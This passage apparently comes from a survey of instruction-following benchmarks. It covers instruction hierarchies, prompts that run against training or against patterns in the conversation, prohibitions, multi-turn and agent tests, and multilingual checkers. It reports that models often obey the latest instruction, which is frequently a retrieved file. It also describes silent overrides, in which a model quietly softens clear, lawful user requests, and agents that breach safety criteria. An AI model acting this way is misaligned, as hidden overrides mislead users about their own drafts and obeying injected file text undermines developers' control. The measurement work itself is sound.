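IHEval, a benchmark from 2025, tests conflicts among all four sources. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that performance on IHEval drops sharply when instructions conflict, and that stating the order of priority in the prompt helps little. *Control Illusion*, by Geng, Li and colleagues, also describes a failure of instruction hierarchies. Its experiments use simple conflicts, such as one instruction asking for English and another for French, and distinguish answers that obey the higher-ranked instruction, obey the lower-ranked one or point out the conflict.

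A model may follow the system prompt only because it already prefers that constraint, so counting how often it does so doesn't show whether the system prompt has any effect. Suppose a model chooses English over French 70% of the time when both instructions are in the user's message. If it also chooses English 70% of the time when the English instruction is in the system prompt, the system prompt has had no effect.

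Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues correct for this in *How Language Models Choose Sides* by also running each conflict with both instructions in the same place. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of constraints that programs can check. Some models gave the system prompt extra weight. For others, the source of an instruction made little difference, and some followed the system prompt less often than the same-place runs predicted.

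Models can also resolve conflicts differently when prompts are realistic. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 50 scenarios in which an agent uses tools or writes files. Each conflict appeared once as bare instructions and once inside ordinary material, including a system prompt of about 200 words, a user request and a file from a code repository. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models followed the developer's instruction in 76% to 85% of the bare conflicts but only 46% to 70% of the realistic ones. One possible reason is that the developer's instruction was now a single sentence in the middle of a long prompt.

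In the realistic version, models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. This favours whoever writes last. In an agent's work, that is often the author of a retrieved file, the lowest-ranked source. The damage isn't universal, though, since realistic text sometimes made models more likely to follow the developer's instruction where its influence had been weak.

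McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), from the company HiddenLayer, tested conflicts between the system prompt and the user separately from conflicts between the user and a tool in *IH-Benchmark*. They found that models with high overall compliance could still be weak on one kind of conflict or one type of requirement. Strengthening the wording of the higher-ranked instruction helped some models more than others. They also scored prompts without any conflict. This check is necessary because a model that ignored everything users asked for would score very well on the conflicts alone.

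### Instructions that go against training

A single instruction can also conflict with what the model usually does. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives a model the same input twice, once with the normal instruction for a task and once with a clearly defined alternative. If the model gives the normal answer both times, it has ignored the alternative. Small Qwen models often did this even when they were good at the normal task. Larger ones generally did better, though not on every task and dataset.

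*Inverse IFEval* (2025), from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, applies the idea to the habits of instruction-tuned models. It reverses the conventions that annotators follow when they write training answers, such as being correct and laying text out neatly. The benchmark has 1,012 prompts of eight types, half in Chinese and half in English. The types include requests for wrong answers, deliberately flawed text, code without comments and unconventional formatting, as well as faulty questions to correct and instructions that change partway through.

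These are some of the English scores, as percentages:

| Model | All types | Deliberately wrong answers | Intentional flaws | Question correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning | 75.7 | 78.9 | 88.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 73.7 | 75.3 | 83.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67.2 | 90.3 | 83.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 54.2 | 58.4 | 56.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 30.8 | 45.0 | 51.9 |
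| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 40.3 | 21.9 | 35.7 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 17.8 |

The paper attributes the failures to "cognitive inertia" from instruction tuning, but it doesn't test this by comparing models trained with and without the conventions. Some scores could have other causes. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1 never gave a deliberately wrong answer when asked to, which might reflect training for accuracy more than a formatting habit. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the current leading models.

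The paper also concludes that reasoning helps, and both Qwen3 models with a reasoning version scored higher overall when using it. But reasoning lowered scores on question correction, where the larger model fell from 34.8% to 5.9%. This may be because a model trained to reason towards an answer keeps looking for one even when the question is flawed.

Judge models scored the answers. Their agreement with human experts rose from 88% to 98% after the team chose the best judge and prompt for each type. If the team measured the 98% on the same answers it used to make those choices, agreement on new answers would be somewhat lower.

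### Instructions against a pattern in the conversation

A model can also pick up a habit from the text in its context, and in-context learning depends on this. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) puts this tendency in conflict with an explicit instruction.

In one test, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 earlier exchanges in which the assistant appears to have answered "EU", and ask another question. In other tests, the model has to produce a full answer, for instance by translating into Russian after a series of French translations. The scores are the percentage of answers that followed the instruction, averaged over 12 conversation lengths:

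| Model | Fixed phrase | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 64 | 92 |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Hermes-4 70B, reasoning | 68 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

(The paper's comparison of reasoning settings gives GPT-5.2 without reasoning 17% for fixed phrases instead of 10%.)

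With fixed phrases, 9 of the 13 main models followed the instruction half the time or less after at most three contrary answers. Neither scores on a test of scientific knowledge nor scores on IFBench predicted which models would keep following the instruction. Reasoning helped both models tested with it, although Hermes sometimes settled on the instructed phrase in its reasoning and then wrote the other one.

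Models resisted longer when their answers were varied. Camassa and Shiller tested whether this was because full answers require attention to the question. Three models had to label each question "science" or "humanities", and they did about as badly as with fixed phrases. But they did at least as well as on the translation and similar tasks when they had to write varied facts about an unrelated topic. So varied wording seems to help models keep following the instruction, probably because a model copies an identical phrase more easily than a general way of answering.

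For some models, compliance depended heavily on what the instruction told them to say. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of fixed-phrase instructions that agreed with its training, such as saying that it loves being helpful or that the earth is round, but only 6% of instructions to say the opposite. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was one percentage point. A test that used only phrases in line with training would therefore have made Opus look nearly as dependable as Llama.

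These answers may not all be failures. Before the model answers, the user has seen up to 50 contrary replies and kept asking questions without complaint. A person in the same position might conclude that the user no longer cares about "USA". Camassa and Shiller also acknowledge the set-up is artificial. But the user never withdrew the instruction, and not objecting to one or two wrong replies is poor evidence of a change of mind.

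Asking models what they will do isn't a substitute for testing them. Their predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting "I will follow the pattern" would have been right about 73% of the time, because the models followed fixed-phrase instructions in only about 27% of these trials. Llama 3.3 70B expected to follow the instruction in 14% of trials but did so in 93%.

### The Stroop test

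The Stroop task, a classic psychological test, sets an instruction against the habit of reading. A person sees colour words printed in ink of another colour, such as "blue" in red, and has to name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that the mismatch slows people down, but they can stay highly accurate over long lists.

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave the task to language models as images, and *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2026. According to the journal's press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of the mismatched colours correctly with 5 words in the list, 57% with 10 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to 20 words and fell to 24% at 40. When lists mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell almost to zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini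 2.5 gave similar results, according to the release.

*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports that accuracy was nearly perfect in a control condition where the coloured items were strings of the letter X. The models could see and name the colours, but they went back to reading when the items were real words. This makes it unlikely that they failed because they lost their place in a crowded image.

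Patel and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism in these models cannot enforce a goal against a stronger response. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Patel told Dolan that more training data could probably let models handle longer lists, and that models that ran code tended to solve the task perfectly. He considers running code a way of avoiding the test. That is fair in a study of how attention works, but a user who wants the colours named has no reason to object to the use of code.

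Camassa and Shiller's results suggest that a model's early mistakes may also contribute to the collapse. If it reads a few words by mistake, its answer then contains examples of reading, which could make the next mistake more likely. Asking about one word at a time would show how much of the collapse comes from this.

### Prohibitions

The instruction "Don't use bullet points" also conflicts with a habit, and it names the thing the model should leave out. Lou and colleagues list negated instructions as an open problem and cite Jang and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models did worse on negated prompts, although size usually improves performance.

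One remedy in the survey is unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the usual answer y when the instruction x has been negated. A simple form of the loss is:

$$L=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{negated}})\big)$$

Suppose the instruction is "Name a city that is not the capital of France". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 1.61. If training lowers the probability to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.11. The survey also mentions further pretraining on examples of wrong answers.

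Unlikelihood training works best when there is one answer to avoid. A ban on bullet points rules out many answers, and a program can reject them all by checking for bullets. Hindsight instruction Replay, the method of Zhang, Yao and colleagues, can also teach a ban because it scores the same text with and without the constraint.

It isn't clear whether current models still break prohibitions more often than positive requests. *Inverse IFEval* includes two relevant types of instruction, writing code without comments and following formatting rules such as a ban on lists and paragraph breaks. On the English prompts, the 22 models tested scored between 61.8% and 86.2% for code without comments and between 16.0% and 72.7% for formatting.

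The comments and formatting columns are probably swapped. The published overall scores are correct only if the comments column covers 41 prompts and the formatting column 99, but the paper gives the opposite counts. About a fifth of the dataset concerns computer science, which fits 99 coding prompts out of 506. If the columns are swapped, leaving out comments was the harder request. Either way, many of these models often broke one kind of prohibition, but the benchmark has no positive version of the same requests for comparison.

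Zhan and colleagues compared positive and "avoid" wordings in their keyword test, but the "avoid" version was a roundabout way of asking for the keyword, so its lower score is better evidence about double negatives than about bans. A fair test would give a model the same task with "write in continuous prose" and with "don't use lists", and count the lists in both sets of answers.

### Changing a request without saying so

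An instruction may also conflict with a model's judgment of what the user should want. The model can refuse openly, or do the task and note its objections. Either way, the user can see the disagreement. In a silent override, the model appears to comply but changes the substance of the request. Someone who asks for strict payment terms and receives softer ones may send the contract without noticing.

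*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026), a December preprint, measures how often this happens in business tasks. Its 145 prompts are clear, lawful work requests from 12 business areas, such as requests to draft negotiated payment terms, write a personnel policy or update an internal API. The model should either write what the user requested or keep its suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. Testing 15 models produced 2,175 answers.

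Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, silently overrode the instruction in 62 of the 145 prompts, or 42.8%. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. AlShikh reports that two models had rates far from the others, so the rate for Opus doesn't represent models in general. The count also depends on a judgement about when a change weakens a request. Softening a deadline clearly does, but adding a sentence of caution to a personnel policy could be a helpful detail or an override.

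IFEval's programs would miss nearly all such changes, since a weakened clause can still have the right length, keywords and format. A rubric would catch them only if one of its questions covered the disputed term. A refusal is easy to detect and would usually count as a failure, so these methods can score an answer that misleads the user higher than a refusal.

Models also often say nothing when the user's own constraints contradict each other. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely told the user about a conflict or asked which constraint to keep, even though they were good at spotting conflicts when asked to look for them. DeepSeek-R1 detected conflicts with an average F1 of 91.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 87.3%.

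The training that Wallace and colleagues propose could encourage a model to ignore instructions without saying so, because it rewards the model for answering as if it had never seen a misaligned instruction. That is harmless when the instruction comes from a stranger's web page, but when a customer asks for French, an English answer with no explanation looks like a mistake, and the customer will probably ask again.

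## Do the results hold in long conversations, agent work and other languages?

IFEval gives a model one message in English and checks one reply. Many people use models in conversations, where a condition from the first message may still apply ten messages later. Others write in other languages or use models as agents, which read files, run programs and call other tools over many steps. A high IFEval score is useful to these users only if it predicts how well the model follows instructions in their setting.

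### Later turns in a conversation

*Multi-IF* (2024) expanded IFEval's prompts into 4,501 conversations in eight languages. Each conversation has three turns, and each turn consists of one user message and the model's reply. All 14 models in the test failed more often with every additional turn.

Those models are now old, but *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, found a similar decline in some newer ones. Its conversations also have three turns, and the constraints accumulate. Gemini 3 Pro passed 100% of first turns and 96% of third turns. Qwen3-235B with reasoning fell from 92% to 68%, and Sabiá-3.1, a model specialised in Portuguese, fell from 97% to 70%. First-turn scores did little to predict this decline. Qwen3-14B passed 95% of first turns but completed only 74% of conversations without a failure, compared with 95% for Gemini 3 Pro.

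Accuracy could fall in a long conversation because of its length or because more constraints apply by the end. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. In 1,245 of its tasks, a simulated user talks to an assistant for 4 to 10 turns and states one to three of IFBench's constraints along the way. The tested model writes only the final reply, which has to meet them all. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. Accuracy did depend on the number of constraints, as it does in a single prompt.

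The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of these tasks, and the average for 14 models was 25.1%. Xu and colleagues contrast this with near-perfect scores on IFEval and conclude that the ability doesn't carry over to conversations. But their test also replaces IFEval's constraints with IFBench's, which are harder even in a single prompt. To isolate the effect of conversation, they would need to give models the same constraints in one message. They also found no difference between 4 and 10 turns, but performance could still drop between 1 and 4.

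Two other papers compare single-turn and multi-turn performance directly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports an average drop of 39%, mostly because models became less reliable. *TurnWise* (2026) concludes that multi-turn conversation is a separate ability that single-turn tests don't measure, and that training on synthetic conversations improves it.

ComplexIF may also understate the harm that long conversations do, because GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies and a weaker model never had to continue from its own mistakes. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes an older benchmark, MT-Eval, on which errors compounded from one exchange to the next. In experiments by Camassa and Shiller, models often copied a pattern of wrong answers already in the conversation, which may help explain why. On SEQUOR, which scores every turn of 50-turn conversations,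 accuracy did fall as the conversations went on.

### Forgetting an instruction or failing to carry it out

A model can break an early instruction because it has lost track of it or because it can't do what the instruction asks. *MMMT-IF* (2024), which uses images as MM-IFEval-Pro does, helps distinguish these causes. It scatters instructions through a long conversation about pictures. On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 81% of the instructions at turn 1 and 64% at turn 20. Repeating all the instructions at the end raised the score by 22.3 points on average, so the models could carry out many of the instructions they had missed. People who wrote reference answers for the same conversations followed 94% of the instructions at each turn.

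ComplexIF's results suggest that newer models lose track of early instructions less often, at least over ten turns. But its conversations are shorter and contain fewer instructions and no pictures.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests a more natural kind of remembering. In one of its 273 conversations, a user planning a children's film festival says at the start that no suggestion may have a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Several messages later, the user asks for historical films without mentioning the ratings again. In another conversation, the user says that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes. A good answer leaves out nuts even though the user never asked the model to. The remaining conversations test whether the model can return to an earlier version of a text and whether it contradicts what it said before.

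These are the percentages of conversations in which the final reply passed, as judged by people:

| Model | Instruction from the first turn | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| o1-preview | 34.3 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.4 | 20.0 |
| Mistral Large | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.9 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 12.5 |

All six models date from 2024. Their scores are low partly because the team kept a conversation in the test only if at least three of these models failed it. If the models answered the same way again, their average could not exceed 50%. The scores therefore show that such failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary conversations. As in ComplexIF, the number of turns had no visible effect.

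MultiChallenge also shows how much a judge model's agreement with human raters depends on the question it receives. Judges that read the whole conversation agreed with the raters only 37% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% when a person had written a yes-or-no question in advance, such as "do any of these recipes contain nuts?"

Developers have a similar problem with system prompts, which should hold for every message a user sends. *SysBench* (2024) pairs 500 system messages with five user turns each, and scores single constraints, whole replies and stability across the conversation. Some of the user messages conflict with the system message, so the model needs to know which takes priority. The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) found that models generally followed role and format requirements more easily than rules about actions and style.

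### The instructions that agents receive

An agent's system prompt is usually much longer than a chat request, because it has to describe the job, the available tools and the correct form of each tool call. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected the system prompts of 50 applications, 40 from GitHub (including the coding assistant Cursor) and 10 from industry. GPT-4o drafted about 20 user requests for each application, and people rewrote them. The 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the longest has 15,630 words.

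Some constraints are conditional, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword *paper*". Others concern tools, for instance which ones the agent may use or what type of value it must supply. Scores are percentages:

| Model | Plain constraints met | Conditional constraints met | Tool constraints met | All constraints met | Instructions followed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
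| o1-mini | 59.8 | 37.5 | 43.2 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 35.1 | 43.2 | 58.5 | 26.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 58.1 | 27.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1 | 41.4 | 44.4 | 57.9 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 36.6 | 43.5 | 53.6 | 19.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.9 | 29.2 | 39.8 | 46.8 | 11.5 |

("All constraints met" is constraint-level accuracy over every type. It includes constraints that the prompt conveys only through examples, on which most models did well.)

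GPT-4o's IFEval score of 87.0 was therefore a poor predictor of how it would handle these prompts. Training on constraints didn't help much. Crab and Conifer, two 7-billion-parameter models trained to follow instructions, met 47.2% and 44.3% of the constraints, about the same as Mistral 7B.

If o1-mini met each constraint independently 59.8% of the time, it would fully follow about 0.2% of instructions with 12 constraints. It actually followed more than a quarter of the instructions in full, so its failures must be concentrated in certain prompts, probably the longer ones. All the models' rates of full compliance were close to zero on instructions of more than 6,000 words.

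Qi and colleagues also examined why conditional constraints are hard. They took the constraints a model had failed, removed the condition and told the model to meet the constraint in every case. If it then succeeded, they concluded that it had misjudged whether the condition applied. Such misjudgments accounted for more than 30% of the failures. The true share may be somewhat lower, because even an unrelated change to a prompt sometimes turns a failure into a success.

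AgentIF tests models released up to spring 2025. It scores one reply to each prompt, so it doesn't show whether an agent still follows its instructions after twenty tool calls.

### Finishing a job without following the instructions

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole tasks. Its 100 tasks come from common requests to personal assistants, such as planning a trip or replying to a clinic. The typical task supplies 188 files, some outdated or contradictory. Twelve models ran in five harnesses, the software that lets a model read files and take actions. Ninety of the tasks have a list of yes-or-no criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets them all.

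In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant for four people with different diets, budgets and schedules, and name the files behind its decision on budget and timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the required files.

An agent completes a task if it achieves the intended result, which here is finding a restaurant that suits everyone. To comply, it must meet the conditions the user or developer set, including any on how it works. In the clinic task, the agent may read a private calendar entry to find a free time but must not mention the entry in its reply, and it can break that rule and still book the right appointment. An agent can also fail a task while breaking very few prohibitions, for example by doing nothing.

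The distinction matters a great deal for the scores. The second column below gives the average share of attempts that passed. The third gives the share of cases in which a model passed three identical attempts out of three. For the last column, Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and scored the attempts again:

| Model | Attempts passed | Passed three times out of three | Attempts passed, ignoring sources |
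|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 70.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 58.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 51.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 31.9% |

GPT-6 Astra gains 8 points when source naming no longer counts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro gains 16. Much of the difference between their scores therefore comes from whether they named sources, as the user had asked. The harness can also affect whether a model does this. In eight of nine attempts at the restaurant task with the Codex harness, GPT-6.1 Sol failed on source naming and nothing else, compared with one of nine with OpenClaw.

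Across all models, 26,151 attempts met every criterion for correct work, and 2,589 of these, or 9.9%, still broke a safety criterion. Some safety criteria require an action rather than prohibit one, so they measure whether the work is complete as much as whether it is safe. In the tasks chosen for public release, the one that attempts failed most often requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that never mentions the pickup fails it.

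GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, also judged the answers to the 90 tasks that have criteria. It agreed with people on 89.9% of a sample of individual criteria, but people overturned 16 of the 80 failures in that sample. One wrongly failed criterion is enough to fail an attempt, so the true pass rates may be higher. In a separate check, the judge scored 40 unchanged answers repeatedly, and 6 of them both passed and failed. This inconsistency also lowers the scores that require three successes in a row.

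Even so, the judge can't explain all the variation between runs. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, in which a fixed script checks the final state of the computer. The best agent completed 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts and 58.6% all four times. The script measures only completion, so it wouldn't detect that an agent had read a file the user had told it to leave alone. Some benchmarks also measure compliance. Koc and colleagues mention ST-WebAgentBench, which grades web tasks on completion and on compliance with written policies.

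### Why a checker can't simply be translated

Lou and colleagues list languages other than English as an open problem because instruction datasets and the models trained on them centre on English. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) is a version of IFEval for French, Japanese and Spanish, and IndicIFEval covers 14 Indic languages. The results of eight models on M-IFEval varied widely between languages and between types of constraint.

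Translating the prompts is the easy part of building such a benchmark. The checking programs rely on features of written English that other languages may lack:

| Constraint | Simple check for English | Problem in another language |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | Split the text at spaces and count the pieces | Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so a whole sentence counts as one |
| Only capital letters | Check that no letter is lower-case | Japanese, Chinese and Hindi have no capital letters |
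| No commas | Search for "," | Japanese uses "、", which the search misses |
| The letter "e" at least six times | Count each "e" | The French word *été* contains no plain "e", so someone has to decide whether "é" counts |

A check that counts words by splitting text at spaces doesn't work for Japanese, which is normally written without spaces between words. A Japanese essay of any length could pass a maximum of 50 words, and almost none could pass a minimum of 400. Software that divides Japanese text into words solves part of the problem, but programs differ in where they divide it, so *tabete imasu* ("is eating") can count as one word or several. A benchmark developer could set the limit in characters instead, but this is a different instruction and may be easier or harder to follow.

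If a developer translated IFEval's capital-letter prompts into French and left the checking program unchanged, even a correct French answer would fail, because the program also requires English.

A lower score in another language can therefore mean that the model follows instructions less well in that language, that the constraint is harder to meet there, or that the checker is wrong. *Multi-IF* found higher error rates in Hindi, Russian and Chinese, and suggests that the models' multilingual abilities are limited. Faulty checks could explain some of the errors in Chinese, which has no capital letters or spaces between words, but they are a less likely explanation for those in Russian, which has both.

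M-IFEval partly avoids these problems by adding constraints designed for each language. For example, a request to write Japanese without kanji, the characters borrowed from Chinese, has no English equivalent. Such constraints test whether a model knows a language's conventions, but scores on them can't be compared with scores in English.

Some general models also do well outside English. On *CAPITU*'s three-turn Portuguese conversations, GPT-5 mini passed every turn 96% of the time and GPT-5 90%. Sabiazinho-4, which specialises in Portuguese, reached 87%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Portuguese has a lot of published text and uses the Latin alphabet, so these scores are weak evidence about languages with less training data or another script.

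Constraints that mean the same in every language, such as valid JSON or exactly four paragraphs, would give a fairer comparison. Researchers could give models the same requests in each language and have native speakers check a sample of the program's results, including answers it marked as failing.
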